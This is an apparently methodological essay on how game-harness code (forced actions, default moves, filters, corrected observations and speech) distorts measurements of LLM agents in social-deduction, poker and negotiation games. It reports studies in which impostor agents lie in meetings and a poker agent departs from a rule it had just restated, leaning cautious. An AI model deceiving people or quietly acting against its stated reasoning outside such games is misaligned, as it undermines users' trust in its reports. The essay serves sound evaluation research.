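*MINDGAMES* silently corrects some invalid moves by the doctor and the detective in Secret Mafia. These corrections let the game finish but hide mistakes about who is still alive. The three highest-ranked entries in the small-model division each played more than 100 games in the final stage, and each had only one game in which no player made an error. Someone who read only the executed moves would think the agents followed the game much better than they did.

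A rule that blocks legal moves, as ARIA's witness check does, can make an agent look cautious. If the harness then discards the blocked proposals, it loses the best evidence of how cautious the model itself is.

Code can force an action, such as Green's meeting call, even when the model has made no error. Parsing failures may occur anywhere in a game, but a forced action always occurs in the situation named in its rule, which is often the one the researcher wants to study. A paper could therefore have a very low override rate across all decisions even though code determined the action in every case that mattered to its claim.

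Forcing a meeting directly raises the number of meetings and the share of bodies reported, but its effect on who wins is less certain. In the regression by Milkowski and Weninger, ejections predicted crew wins and discussions did not, which suggests that forced meetings would help the crew mainly when they lead to the right ejection. The study didn't force any meetings, so this is only an association. The effect also depends on the rules, because a meeting in ARIA's version delays the next kill even if nobody is ejected.

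### Forfeits

As in Colonel Blotto, a harness can count invalid play as a loss, which gives the opponent a win it may not have earned. Invalid play ended many games of Codenames, a word game in *MINDGAMES* in which two teams of two compete to find their own words on a shared board. One member of each team gives clues, and a clue that directly reveals a hidden word ends the game at once. This happened in 339 of the 879 games in the final stage.

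The top-ranked small-model agent in Secret Mafia forfeited four of its 130 games, while its opponents forfeited 61. Forfeited games lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with the usual eight to 12. An agent can therefore climb the ranking by staying in the game while others break the rules, which the organisers call the error-survival confound. They suggest treating a ranking mainly as a measure of outlasting opponents who fail when more than about 30% of games contain errors and the typical failed game ends before half its expected length.

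The arena was meant to compare social and strategic reasoning, and a three-turn game gives agents little chance to show either, though never breaking the rules is a useful skill. Lorè and colleagues exclude a pairing with an error instead of awarding a win, which keeps the error from distorting the partner's record.

### Forced actions in the agent's history

As in Green's case, an override can also affect later decisions that the code doesn't change, because the history that most agents receive before each move usually lists executed actions. In the games run by Lorè and colleagues, the prompt includes the line "You chose B, they chose A", with the letters filled in from the last round. If the B came from the code, the line wrongly attributes that choice to the model.

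In the earlier notation, the observation after a turn contains the executed action, *g*(*a*, *s*), instead of the proposed action, *a*. The model's next choice therefore depends partly on the guardrail, even if the guardrail does not fire again.

Suppose two models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and both intend to cooperate. In round 3, the first model's reply is unreadable, so the code plays B (defect) for it. In round 4, both models read that the first one defected, and the second may retaliate. The first may then retaliate in turn, and by round 6 they may both be proposing B in readable replies. A log would correctly attribute these later actions to the models, but the code made the defection that led to them. Only one of the 20 decisions was overridden, but that override could have influenced all 14 decisions in rounds 4 to 10.

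There is some evidence that a single line of history can make this much difference. In a follow-up experiment, Lorè and colleagues took decisions from finished games and replaced the last line of the history. The new line always listed A as the model's action and either A or B as the partner's. They then added a message in which the partner either promised to seek mutual benefit or announced a selfish aim, and calculated how likely the model was to switch actions between rounds.

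For Gemma, the selfish message raised expected switching by 11.9 percentage points, compared with the cooperative message, when the history showed that the partner had just played A. When that one letter was changed to B, the selfish message reduced expected switching by 24.3 points. This experiment varied the partner's action and kept the model's own fixed, so it does not measure the effect of falsely telling a model "You chose B", but it shows that the models use this line of the prompt.

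Models that alternate between actions could be especially sensitive to an inserted action. Without messages, 91.5% of Qwen agents switched actions at all nine opportunities. Lorè and colleagues point out that a tendency to avoid the most recent action would produce this pattern. If such a model responds to the history line, one inserted action could flip every move that follows.

The researchers' rule of ending a pairing after an error prevents most of this contamination. They seem to have relaxed it in a later experiment, where they removed part of the models' internal activity during play. One Falcon game contains six default actions, more than two players can produce in a single round, so the game must have continued after the first default action. The researchers repeated the analysis without the affected games and reached the same conclusions.

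Researchers could tell the model the truth instead, for example "Your reply was unreadable, so the program played B". This removes the false attribution, but it may also make the model more careful about its format or lead it to treat the B as an accident. The partner needs the same explanation, or it will respond to a technical fault as if it were a betrayal. Keeping the model's raw replies in the prompt isn't enough to fix the false attribution, because the model may then read its own "A" followed by a false record that it chose B.

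### Filters and state summaries

The simplest change to an observation is a filter, which removes information before the model receives it. Filters can enforce the rules of a game, like the code that hid the role list from players in the Werewolf study. In *QUACK*, Yuan, Song and colleagues (2026) built a game similar to Among Us with filters that serve the same purpose. At each step, models receive a text summary and two images, one showing the layout of the map without the other players and one showing only the players and bodies that the agent can currently perceive.

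Other filters exist for convenience and can make a model look worse than it is. ARC Prize's standard LLM agent keeps a conversation history of at most ten messages. If the agent repeats a mistake from much earlier, it may have failed to learn, or the code may have dropped the message it could have learned from. A filter that removes too little can make a model look better than it is. For instance, if the filter misses a role name, an agent may appear very good at deduction.

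Code can also describe the state for the model. In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) tested agents on small grid worlds in which a rule-based program describes each scene in words. Their agent calls the model twice per step, first to summarise the parts of the description that matter for the task, then to choose an action based on that summary. In the hardest task, which involves moving objects in several steps, this agent succeeded in up to 72.5% of attempts, while a standard agent with the same underlying model succeeded in none.

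The summary alone does not explain this difference. Fernandes and colleagues also used an automated search to rewrite the prompts, and before this search, their two-call agent did almost as badly as the standard one. Every agent also received the rule-based description of the grid, so the experiment measures how well the model acts on a correct description. It does not show whether the model could have read the grid by itself.

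Yuan and colleagues tested how much their agents needed the images by running 30 games with the text summary alone. All the players used GPT-5.5. Task efficiency (progress on tasks relative to movement) fell from 78.6% to 74.8%, and the average game grew from 18.2 to 20.6 time steps. The agents could still play the game, and they made the same kinds of false statement as before. The images helped with planning, but the text seems to have given the agents most of what they needed.

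### Corrected perception

A filter or summary usually processes every observation the same way. Code can also correct a particular gap or error, such as a body missing from the description of a room.

After the code corrects an observation, the model still chooses its own action, so a log of where each action came from would show nothing unusual. But the model has chosen based on different information. Finishing a task is a sensible choice for Green when the prompt leaves out Blue's body, but so is reporting the body once the code adds it. A high reporting rate after this correction shows that the model usually reports a body when the prompt mentions one, not that it would have noticed the body in an image.

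The correction may also give an agent information that accurate perception would not. ARIA's position tracking can detect someone behind a wall, whom a player with perfect eyesight could not see. A researcher who wants to compensate for weak vision needs to limit the correction to what the agent's character could have seen. Otherwise, the experiment changes the rules of the game as well as the agent's abilities.

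### What agents tell one another

One agent's speech is part of another agent's observation, so code that corrects speech affects everyone who hears it. Suppose Yellow says in a meeting, "I saw White in storage", but White was in the electrical room. A guardrail could check this claim against the game's records and change "storage" to "the electrical room". The other players would then vote based on accurate information that no player had supplied.

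Using code to correct players' false statements would distort a study of deception in two ways. It would remove honest mistakes, making crewmates look more reliable than they are. It would also remove the impostor's lies, or expose them if the code marked each correction, and in both cases the crew would get accurate information they could not otherwise count on.

Milder changes to speech are common. Several teams in *MINDGAMES* had their models write private reasoning before each public statement, and code passed on only the statement. This stops a mafia player from revealing its role in its reasoning, so the harness is partly responsible for the agent's ability to keep a secret. In the games run by Lorè and colleagues, the code replaces an empty message with "No message sent", which the partner could take as a deliberate refusal to talk. Their prompt also warns that long messages will be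 cut off, but the code never does this. The warning may still lead models to write shorter messages.

Yuan and colleagues leave false statements in place and score them afterwards. Their game has five crewmates (Geese) and one impostor (a Duck), and the game engine records each player's location at every time step. After the game, a language model extracts the factual claims from each statement made in a meeting, such as who was in which room. Fixed code then compares each claim with the record for the relevant period. A human checked 200 extracted claims and found that both the extraction and the verdict were right for 199.

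Across 270 games with three models, 15.1% of the verifiable claims crewmates made about where people were or whom they had seen were false. The detailed results show that this is the rate for all three models combined, although the paper's abstract attributes it to the strongest agent. For GPT-5.5, whose crews won most often (81.1% of games), the rate was 16.4%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest rate, at 11.5%. If code had corrected the statements during play, nobody could have measured these rates from the meetings.

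Correcting the players' testimony would probably have changed the games too. In 43.4% of accusations, another player had already named the same suspect in that meeting, so correcting what that player said could have changed whom the others suspected and how they voted. Another 45.0% of accusations rested on something the accuser had seen, and 11.5% had neither kind of support.

Scoring afterwards also preserves the impostors' lies. About 22.1% of the Ducks' verifiable claims were false, and almost all of these directly contradicted the record instead of bending the truth. When a Duck told a verifiable lie in a meeting, the crew ejected that Duck only 75.2% of the time. A live correction would have hidden how often the crew failed to act on the evidence.

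### Errors of observation, belief and action

Green may leave Blue's body unreported because of an error in observation, belief or action. In the first case, Green's model didn't receive or detect the information about the body. In the second, it wrongly inferred that someone had already reported the body. In the third, it interpreted the situation correctly but chose a poor action. A forced meeting hides which error occurred, because the executed action is the same in all three cases. Adding the body to the prompt addresses only errors of observation.

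In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) measured models' beliefs separately from their actions. They tested three open-weight models on simple two-player games, a form of poker, and The Chameleon, in which one player must hide that it doesn't know a secret word. The prompts gave the models an accurate history of play, so errors in the supplied observations could not explain the results.

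To estimate a model's beliefs, the researchers trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity just before it acted. The probes predicted a hidden fact, such as the opponent's strategy or secret card. The researchers also asked the model directly. In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's answers. This suggests that a model may hold useful information that it fails to report, although a successful probe doesn't prove that the model uses that information.

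The beliefs had weaknesses. When the models only had to match an opponent to one of two known strategies, probes on the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When each opponent used different strategies in different kinds of round, accuracy fell below 65%. The models also updated their beliefs less well in response to new evidence as play went on. In the simple games, the match between their updates and the mathematically correct ones fell to less than half its initial level by round 10.

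For Llama 3.1 70B, the opponent's first and latest actions were the easiest to recover from the model's internal activity, and those in the middle were the hardest. An override that sets the opponent's first action to a default may therefore influence the model more than the same override in the middle of the game.

The larger problem was turning beliefs into actions. Sobotka and colleagues calculated what each model would have earned in the simple games if it had always made the best response to its decoded belief. This would have increased the payoff in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement over the model's actual play, which closed only 34.4% of the gap between random and optimal play.

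Part of the explanation was a preference for the letter A. The models often gave A a probability above 90% when it was the best response, but when B was best, its probability was much lower and varied widely. The models still preferred A after the researchers swapped the labels. In a smaller, more recent test, the gap between belief and action almost disappeared for GPT-5.4 mini with two actions but returned with three.

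A corrected observation would do little for a model that already has the information and fails to act on it. A forced action would raise the payoff, but the improvement would come from the code. Sobotka and colleagues tried an intermediate approach, writing the model's decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' actions considerably but did not consistently increase their payoffs. It also reduced the preference for A, even though the added belief came only from the model's own activity. So when a supplied summary improves an agent's play, the agent may have lacked the information, or it may have had it and needed the prompt to repeat it.

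## Telling a parsing failure from a strategic choice

A crewmate that says nothing in a meeting may be hiding something, or its model's reply may have been cut off at the token limit before it reached the message. The executed action is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the raw reply, the technical record of the model call and the state of the game at that moment. The researcher can then classify the turn by asking five questions in order and stopping at the first "no".

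1. Did the model return any text? If a timeout or a server error prevented it, the turn has no reply and holds no evidence about strategy. The code can repeat the same request.
2. Did the reply reach its end? Model providers usually report whether a reply stopped at the token limit. A truncated reply may name an option that the model was about to reject, so the code shouldn't take an action from it. It can repeat the request with a higher limit, as long as the same policy applies to every model in the study.
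3. Does the reply contain one clear choice? If a person can see the choice and the parser can't, the code can repair the format. If the reply names two competing actions or none, it is unreadable. The code can ask again, but it can't recover a choice from the text.
4. Do the rules allow the action? If they don't, the reply is readable but illegal. The code can reject the action and ask for another, but if it picks the replacement itself, the replacement is the code's move.
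5. Does the action follow from the reasoning the model gave? If it doesn't, the environment should still execute the action, and the log should mark the mismatch.

A turn that passes all five questions is a legal and consistent action, so a guardrail that changes it changes the strategy, even if the move is poor. Only repairs that come from the first three questions can leave the strategy alone, because they deliver the model's choice or ask for it again. But asking again, as with the retries described earlier, favours whichever choice the model writes more cleanly.

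A higher token limit doesn't fix every truncated reply. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of agents working with files and databases. The models could write up to 8,000 tokens per step, which was enough for any correct answer. Replies that hit the limit usually came from a model repeating itself or copying data into its text.

Researchers may be tempted to intervene when an agent makes a legal but losing move. In *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026), the harness undoes certain bad moves and lets the agent try again. In Connect Four, it undoes a move that lets the opponent win immediately, which the code checks by trying every reply. This is useful because the experiment is about how agents respond to feedback. In a study of how well a model plays, undoing these moves would erase mistakes that should be counted.

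### False mismatches

Researchers can easily misjudge whether an agent's action matches its reasoning, because they first have to extract a conclusion from the reasoning. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, measured how often LLM agents playing Texas Hold'em poker acted against their own conclusions. One parser searched the reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match as the conclusion. By this measure, Claude Haiku 4.5's action differed from its conclusion in 26.4% of decisions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's did in 22.0%.

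The prompt also asked the models to state their decision on a separate labelled line. When Wang compared that line with the action, the mismatch rates fell to 0.7% and 1.8%. The phrase parser had often picked up an option that the model mentioned only in passing. A guardrail that used this parser to make actions match the reasoning would have changed many actions that already matched the model's stated decision.

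Roig found cases in which a model reasoned correctly and then wrote the wrong output. But a reader can't always tell such a slip from a last-minute change of plan, and a program certainly can't. Executing the written action and marking where it differs from the reasoning at least keeps the evidence in the log.

### Silence and refusal

When a model returns no action, it is hard to tell whether it failed or chose to do nothing. The simplest remedy is to make doing nothing an explicit action. In *Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026), two models play a strategy game in which "wait" is on the list of actions. If three attempts at a turn fail, the engine pauses the match and later runs the same turn again, so a failure is never logged as a wait. The models chose to wait in 73 of 5,258 actions. Of the 108 turns with at least one failed attempt, only two used up all three, so the rule rarely interrupted a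 match.

In Among Us meetings, the prompt could offer "say nothing" as an option, so that researchers could tell a strategic choice to stay silent from a failure that produced an empty reply. But listing the option may make the models choose silence more often.

Resignation can also be confused with a failure to give a valid command. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026), a benchmark based on Chinese chess, separates resignations from games that a model lost through an invalid or missing command. When the models could see the board, 18.4% of failed trials ended in resignation and 76.1% in ordinary losses. With restricted observation, only 3.2% ended in resignation, while 28.2% ended in invalid or missing commands and 66.0% in ordinary losses. A harness that counted every failure except ordinary losses as "gave up" would report 23.9% and 34.0%, which would hide the change in the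 main cause from resignation to invalid or missing commands.

Refusing to play the game is different from refusing something within it. An agent that opposes a proposal or walks out of a negotiation has made a legal move. But suppose White's model, playing the impostor, replies, "I won't lie to the other players." The parser would find no action, so the reply would count as unreadable under the third question, even though any person could understand it.

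The log needs a separate category for replies in which the model refuses to lie. If the code replaces White's refusal with an abstention, White looks like a cautious liar. If the code prompts White again more firmly, White may lie, and the result won't show that the model first refused. These refusals would also occur mostly among impostors, so they could distort the very comparison that a deception study is designed to make. Someone has to read a sample of the unparsed replies to find them, because a keyword search could also match ordinary play such as "I can't vote for Green."

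### Illegal moves and mistaken beliefs

An illegal move can reveal how the model represents the game. In Ricci's game, each player sees only part of the map, and the engine rejected 295 of the 5,258 actions. Only 14 of these named an action type that didn't exist, which is close to a format error. In 101 cases the model tried to act on a square it could not see, in 55 it gave orders to a unit that it didn't own or that wasn't there, and in 14 it tried to attack a square with no valid enemy on it.

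Ricci treats these last three groups, about 58% of the illegal actions, as failures to keep track of the game rather than to understand the rules. This is convincing when a model gives orders to a destroyed unit, but less so when it acts on an unseen square, because it might do that as a gamble or because it has forgotten that the rules forbid it. The model's reasoning before the move could help to distinguish these explanations, if the harness keeps it.

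Models can also misread rules by assuming what seems sensible instead of what is written. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) gave models the formal rules of various games and asked them to work out what would happen next. The rules of one game, *farmers*, lacked two provisions that common sense would suggest, and the models proceeded as if they were present. When asked directly whether the rules contained mistakes, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the missing provisions. In another game, which allowed movement in only four directions, models proposed diagonal moves.

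Like the silent corrections in Secret Mafia, code that replaced a diagonal move with the nearest legal one would hide the model's misunderstanding. Code that fills in missing steps can hide planning errors in the same way. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) tested models on household tasks and classed missing steps as a separate kind of planning error. For example, a model might send a seated character somewhere without first having it stand up. A program could easily insert "stand up", but noticing that the character is seated is part of the planning that the benchmark tests.

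### An audit of a negotiation study

In a negotiation, the default action may look like a hard bargaining position. *When Reasoning Models Hurt Behavioral Simulation* (Andric, 2026; also titled *Diversity Without Fidelity*) tested whether models that reason more better simulate human negotiators. Five agents, representing firms, a public-interest group and other institutions, negotiated for up to 15 turns. Two scenarios concerned limits on financial trading, and one emergency power cuts. On each turn, an agent could support the current proposal, oppose it, concede a point, make a counterproposal or leave.

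Andric compared three settings. In the first, the models had no special help. In the second, they kept a private notebook with five fields: their own concessions, the other side's concessions, the current state, an assessment of the opponents, and the open issues. In the third, the provider's built-in reasoning was on. Each combination of model, scenario and setting, called a cell, had 15 runs.

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 runs ended without agreement, whether or not built-in reasoning was on. The exception used GPT-4.1. With the notebook, 141 of 180 runs ended in agreement. Andric concluded that stronger reasoning can make a model better at strategy but worse at simulating people who compromise.

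When the harness couldn't parse a turn, it recorded OPPOSE by default, which favours the paper's claim. These errors were also more common with built-in reasoning. In the first scenario, only four of Gemini's 15 reasoning runs had no errors, compared with all 15 of its notebook runs. Andric discarded one batch that contained only inserted OPPOSE turns and would have looked like perfectly rigid bargaining.

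Andric could find that batch because the parser tags each turn with its provenance, meaning whether the executed action came from the model, a repair, a default or a forced rule. The audit uses these tags in three checks.

The mechanical check traces how an inserted OPPOSE affects the label for how a run ended. A run is labeled a compromise if at least 30% of its last ten turns are concessions and at least two agents made them. An OPPOSE affects the label only by taking up a turn in which the agent might have conceded. It doesn't cancel any agent's concession.

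The accounting check counts non-genuine turns, which are those the models did not produce themselves. Defaults made up at most 5.3% of the turns in a cell, and all non-genuine turns, including defaults, made up at most 8.9%. In a cell of 15 full-length runs (225 turns), that is at most 12 defaults and 20 non-genuine turns in total.

A run with no real concessions is labeled a compromise only if at least three of its last ten turns were recoded as concessions, so 20 recoded turns could change the label of at most six such runs. But a run that already has two real concessions among its last ten turns needs only one recoded turn, so we can't tell from the totals alone how many labels changed.

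The last check is a worst-case recode. It repeats the analysis with every action not made by the model set to the value least favourable to the paper's claim, which here is CONCEDE. The table shows an invented run in which agents A to E speak in a fixed order.

| Turn | Agent | Executed action | Provenance | After the recode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | A | COUNTER | Model | COUNTER |
| 7 | B | COUNTER | Model | COUNTER |
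| 8 | C | CONCEDE | Model | CONCEDE |
| 9 | D | COUNTER | Model | COUNTER |
| 10 | E | OPPOSE | Default | CONCEDE |
| 11 | A | COUNTER | Model | COUNTER |
| 12 | B | COUNTER | Model | COUNTER |
| 13 | C | COUNTER | Model | COUNTER |
| 14 | D | OPPOSE | Default | CONCEDE |
| 15 | E | COUNTER | Model | COUNTER |

Before the recode, one of the last ten turns (10%) is a concession, so the run counts as ending without agreement. After it, three are concessions (30%), from agents C, D and E, and the run counts as a compromise. If the default at turn 10 had come at turn 4 instead, it would have fallen outside the last ten turns. The share would have been 20%, and the run would still have counted as ending without agreement.

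When Andric applied the recode to the real runs, at most three of the 15 runs in a DeepSeek cell changed to agreement, and at least 12 still ended without agreement. DeepSeek with the notebook reached agreement in 13 or 14 of 15 runs in every scenario. This difference is far too large to come only from the defaults relabelling outcomes.

DeepSeek was more exposed to the recode than the other models because, in each scenario, between 10 and 14 of its 15 reasoning runs included at least one genuine turn of support or concession. GPT-5.2 with built-in reasoning made a counterproposal on all 225 turns in the first scenario, so there was nothing to recode. Such uniformity would be weak evidence of a strategic choice without a record of where each action came from, since the discarded batch was uniform too.

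The notebook runs don't need the same recode, because they are used to claim that agents do reach agreement, and an inserted OPPOSE already counts against that claim.

### What the recode leaves out

A worst-case recode changes the labels on past turns but keeps the other agents' replies. If agent E had conceded at turn 10 in the invented run, agent A might have responded with a concession at turn 11. The recode therefore gives the worst case only for the recorded turns, and the true effect of a default could be larger. Only a rerun without the defaults could show how the negotiation would have continued.

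Defaults can also distort measures other than the outcome. Andric uses entropy to measure how varied the actions in a run are. A run of 15 identical counterproposals scores 0, but replacing one with an inserted OPPOSE raises the score to 0.35 bits. In the first scenario, Gemini averaged 0.041 with neither aid and 0.409 with built-in reasoning. Since most of the reasoning runs contained errors, some of this increase may have come from the harness. Andric avoids the problem in a later classification of the failed negotiations by using only actions the models produced themselves.

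Three cells with high reasoning effort failed the audit, and Andric doesn't explicitly identify them. One is probably a GPT-5.2 cell that combined the notebook with built-in reasoning. All 15 of its runs ended without agreement, but every run also contained errors, so its result is weak evidence that reasoning cancels the benefit of the notebook.

Another reanalysis drops every run that contains an error. For Gemini and DeepSeek, 36 of the 90 runs with built-in reasoning remain, and all 36 ended without agreement. Of the 90 notebook runs, 69 remain, and 64 of these ended in agreement. Dropping runs removes the defaults and any reactions to them, but it keeps only runs in which the model followed the format throughout, and these may differ from the rest. In the power-cut scenario, only three of DeepSeek's 15 notebook runs remain. The recode keeps every run but leaves the replies as they were,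 including any reactions to the defaults. The two methods have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that their results agree.

### Controls with scripted agents and other notebooks

Even if the models produced nearly all the turns, the scenarios or the outcome rule might have made agreement impossible without a notebook. Andric tested this by replacing the models with simple programs, which never write an unreadable reply. Programs that followed a time-based policy reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. The same policy with 10% random actions reached agreement in 13, as did a mixture of policies. Programs that accepted a good-enough deal reached agreement in seven runs, and reciprocal programs and hardliners in none.

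The environment allows agreement without a notebook and deadlock without any parsing failures. The two policies that never reached agreement differed in whether they softened. The hardliners never softened, like GPT-5.2 with built-in reasoning, but 10 of the 15 reciprocal runs contained some softening, as DeepSeek's reasoning runs often did.

This resemblance doesn't prove that DeepSeek was following a reciprocal strategy. If it was, though, inserted OPPOSE turns could matter more than the recode suggests, because a reciprocating agent would respond to each one with more opposition.

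Andric also tested different versions of the notebook with Gemini in the first scenario, running each version ten times. The agents reached agreement in all ten runs with both the original wording and a more permissive version, but in only one of ten with a version that cut the notes very short. Taking notes is evidently not enough on its own. The notebook also has the agents record concessions and open issues, which Andric acknowledges may steer them towards compromise. If so, part of their willingness to compromise comes from the harness, even though the parser doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

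### A poker rule that agents break

The code in the negotiation study could have made the models appear to have a disposition they lacked, but a guardrail can also hide a real one. Wang's poker agents illustrate this because their replies show each step from the estimates to the action.

In Wang's main test, the prompt asked the agent to estimate its equity (roughly, its chance of winning the hand), estimate its pot odds (the cost of calling divided by the size of the pot after the call), restate a rule from the prompt, and give its decision, each on its own labelled line. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if equity exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

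In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, and restated the rule correctly. Its equity was well above the rule's threshold of 0.217, so the rule required a raise. The agent called instead, explaining that the hand had only "marginal strength" against several opponents. The reply was readable, the call was legal, and the action matched the stated decision, so the failure occurred before parsing, between the agent's reasoning and its decision.

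Haiku broke its restated rule in this way in 218 of 1,928 decisions, or 11.3%. In all but one of them, it chose a more cautious action than the rule required. A model that couldn't compare two numbers would make mistakes in both directions, so Haiku's mistakes look much more like a preference for caution.

If the harness had included a guardrail that enforced the rule using the agent's own estimates, it would have turned this call and most of the other cautious choices into raises. A researcher might well see the guardrail as correcting arithmetic slips. But the agent would then appear to follow its rule in the executed actions, and the researcher would miss the study's clearest finding about the model.

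In a new run, Wang left the decision with the model but gave half the agents an added instruction to apply the rule mechanically and raise even with a weak-looking hand. Rule-breaking fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and 96.4% of the remaining violations were still cautious. Instructions can therefore partly change the agents' preference for caution, which would not have been visible if a guardrail had forced the raise.

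The caution was less clearly a mistake. The prompt supplied the rule word for word, so an agent that restated it may have been copying it without accepting it. The rule also ignores things a poker player would consider, such as the number of opponents still in the hand. Wang's check still shows that the model departed from a rule it had just written down, and a guardrail would have removed that evidence too.

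Wang also excluded the 5.1% of replies that were truncated or didn't follow the format, instead of scoring the fallback action. If the fallback had been a fold or a check, scoring it would have counted a technical fault as caution.

### When failures cluster

Leaving out failed replies does no harm if they are random. A few missing turns then reduce the amount of data but don't favour any result. For a given situation, the share of action *a* among the readable replies is

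P(*a* | readable) = P(*a*) × P(readable | *a*) / P(readable).

This equals the true share, P(*a*), only if replies that choose *a* are readable as often as replies in general. Suppose a model concedes half the time, but 60% of its concessions are readable, compared with 90% of its other moves. Concessions then make up 40% of the readable replies. More runs won't correct this error, and researchers can't detect it from the data because they don't know which of the unreadable replies were concessions.

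As with ARIA's fallbacks, comparing models or settings also requires failures to be about equally common on both sides, and often they aren't. In Andric's study, errors affected 54 of the 90 runs in which Gemini and DeepSeek used built-in reasoning, but only 21 of their 90 notebook runs.

Reasoning does not always make models worse at following the required format. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) had models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. Failures to produce a valid action in time ended 71.9% of games for models without reasoning training, but only 24.4% for models with it. A default that counts against the failing player would have favoured the reasoning models here, whereas in Andric's negotiations it made them look more rigid.

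How timeouts are treated can also skew the comparison. Kolasani and colleagues give timeouts in reasoning models as an example of a technical error. They excluded games with such errors from the matches against the random player but included them in the matches against a chess engine, to reflect real use. Either approach is defensible, but the choice affects some models more than others.

Failures can also cluster in a few models. In Ricci's matches, two versions of Kimi filled 10 of the 108 player slots but produced 48 of the 79 malformed replies. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Mistral Large 3 and MiniMax M2.5 forfeited 310 and 313 of their 357 restricted-observation trials before playing a move, so their scores in that setting barely measure how well they play. In *MINDGAMES*, a small group of models with unusually many errors skewed the overall results of Secret Mafia.

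Failures are also more common in some situations than in others. *ChessArena* (2025) found that unreadable replies and illegal moves became less common later in the game and more common when there were more legal moves. So dropping the failures would leave too few of the complicated positions, where strategy probably matters most.

A researcher who finds such a cluster can still work out how unusual the missing replies would have to be to overturn the result. The same method gives bounds on a win rate. In Wang's study, DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its restated rule in 3.1% of its parsed decisions, and Haiku did so in 11.3%. But only 62% of DeepSeek's replies contained the labelled decision, compared with 95% of Haiku's. DeepSeek's overall rate would match Haiku's 11.3% only if it broke the rule in about a quarter of its missing decisions, eight times as often as in its parsed ones.

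## How overrides change the measured result

After logging the source of every action, a researcher still has to work out how the overrides changed the win rate or the count of deceptive acts. The answer depends on how many games the overrides affected, what the code did in those games, and what the researcher wants to claim.

### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a paper reports that crewmates won 59% of their games of Among Us, in a harness that calls a meeting whenever a crewmate stands beside an unreported body. Someone could use this figure to support three kinds of claim:

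- A system claim is about the model and harness together. Crewmates run by this model win 59% of games when the rule is in place.
- A counterfactual claim is about what the model would do without the rule, in a harness that is otherwise the same.
- A capability claim is about what the model can do once a named obstacle is out of the way. For example, crewmates may be good at identifying the impostor once someone has called a meeting.

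A run with the guardrail on directly supports only the system claim. For the counterfactual claim, the researcher needs a run without the rule, or at least limits on what such a run could have shown. The researcher must also define "without the rule". If the rule forces an action, removing it means executing the model's proposal instead. If the rule supplies a default, there is no proposal to execute, so the researcher has to say whether the game would stop, ask the model again or use a different default.

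An override can support a claim about the model's capability only if it removes an obstacle and leaves the behaviour under study to the model. The meeting rule can't support a claim about reporting bodies, because the code does the reporting. ARIA's position tracking is better suited to a capability claim, because the model still decides whom to follow and when to attack.

Researchers also have to identify correctly which obstacle an override removes. The tracking that Ahn and colleagues used also locates players behind walls, so their matches show what impostors can do when code gives them more information than good eyesight would.

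In Andric's negotiation experiments with Gemini, the variety of moves, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.10 at medium reasoning effort to 0.45 at high effort in one trading scenario, and from 0.06 to 0.47 in the power-cut scenario. The model produced only 58% and 56% of the high-effort turns, and inserted OPPOSE turns inflate the score, so these increases don't show that more reasoning makes Gemini a more flexible negotiator. Andric therefore separates claims about the system from claims about the model. The paper treats these runs as evidence that heavy reasoning makes the output format harder to follow, and makes no claim from them about how Gemini bargains.

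### How small rates accumulate

Call a game touched if at least one override occurs in it. Let *r* be the probability that a guardrail changes any one decision, and *T* the number of decisions in a game, counting every player. If overrides are independent, a decision escapes with probability 1 − *r*, and all *T* decisions escape with probability (1 − *r*)^*T*. So

share of games touched = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*T*.

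With an override rate of *r* = 2% and *T* = 40 decisions per game, the probability of at least one override in a game is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. A paper could accurately report that the model made 98% of the decisions, even though code intervened in more than half of the games.

| Override rate per decision | 15 decisions | 40 decisions | 150 decisions | 400 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 4% | 14% | 33% |
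| 0.5% | 7% | 18% | 53% | 87% |
| 2% | 26% | 55% | 95% | over 99.9% |

To keep the share of games with at least one override below 5% when *T* = 40, the override rate must be under 0.13%, or about one decision in 780.

Errors also accumulate over a run in Andric's data. When DeepSeek negotiated with built-in reasoning in the power-cut scenario, 6.7% of its turns did not come from the model. If errors occurred independently at that rate, about 65% of 15-turn runs would contain at least one, and 10 of the 15 runs (67%) contained a format or provider error. That count also includes errors on turns with a valid action but a badly formatted explanation, so the close match is partly luck.

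Two agents with the same override rate can differ in the share of their games that contain at least one override. In *Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a benchmark in which low-cost models play a new strategy game, one agent made about 76 model calls per game and another about 136. If code had replaced 0.5% of each agent's replies, it would have affected 32% of the first agent's games and 49% of the second's. The second agent's win rate would then reflect more help or interference from the code than the first's.

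### When overrides cluster

The formula is valid only if overrides are independent, and often they aren't. A provider may go offline for an hour, or a model may get stuck in a position it can't describe in the required format, and either can cause several overrides in a row.

In 100 games of 40 decisions each, an override rate of 2% means 80 overrides. They could affect as many as 80 games, if no game has more than one, or as few as two, if they fill every decision in those games. If overrides were independent, they would affect about 55 games. A reader therefore can't work out the number of affected games from the rate alone. When some games are more prone to overrides than others, fewer games are affected than independence would predict, but those games contain more overrides on average.

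The discarded batch in Andric's study is an extreme case because a provider error replaced every turn in 45 runs. Had Andric kept them among the 495 runs in the main comparison, they would have supplied about 9% of all turns. At that rate, the formula predicts that errors would affect 76% of runs. Apart from ordinary errors elsewhere, this error affected only 9%, but no model made any decisions in those runs.

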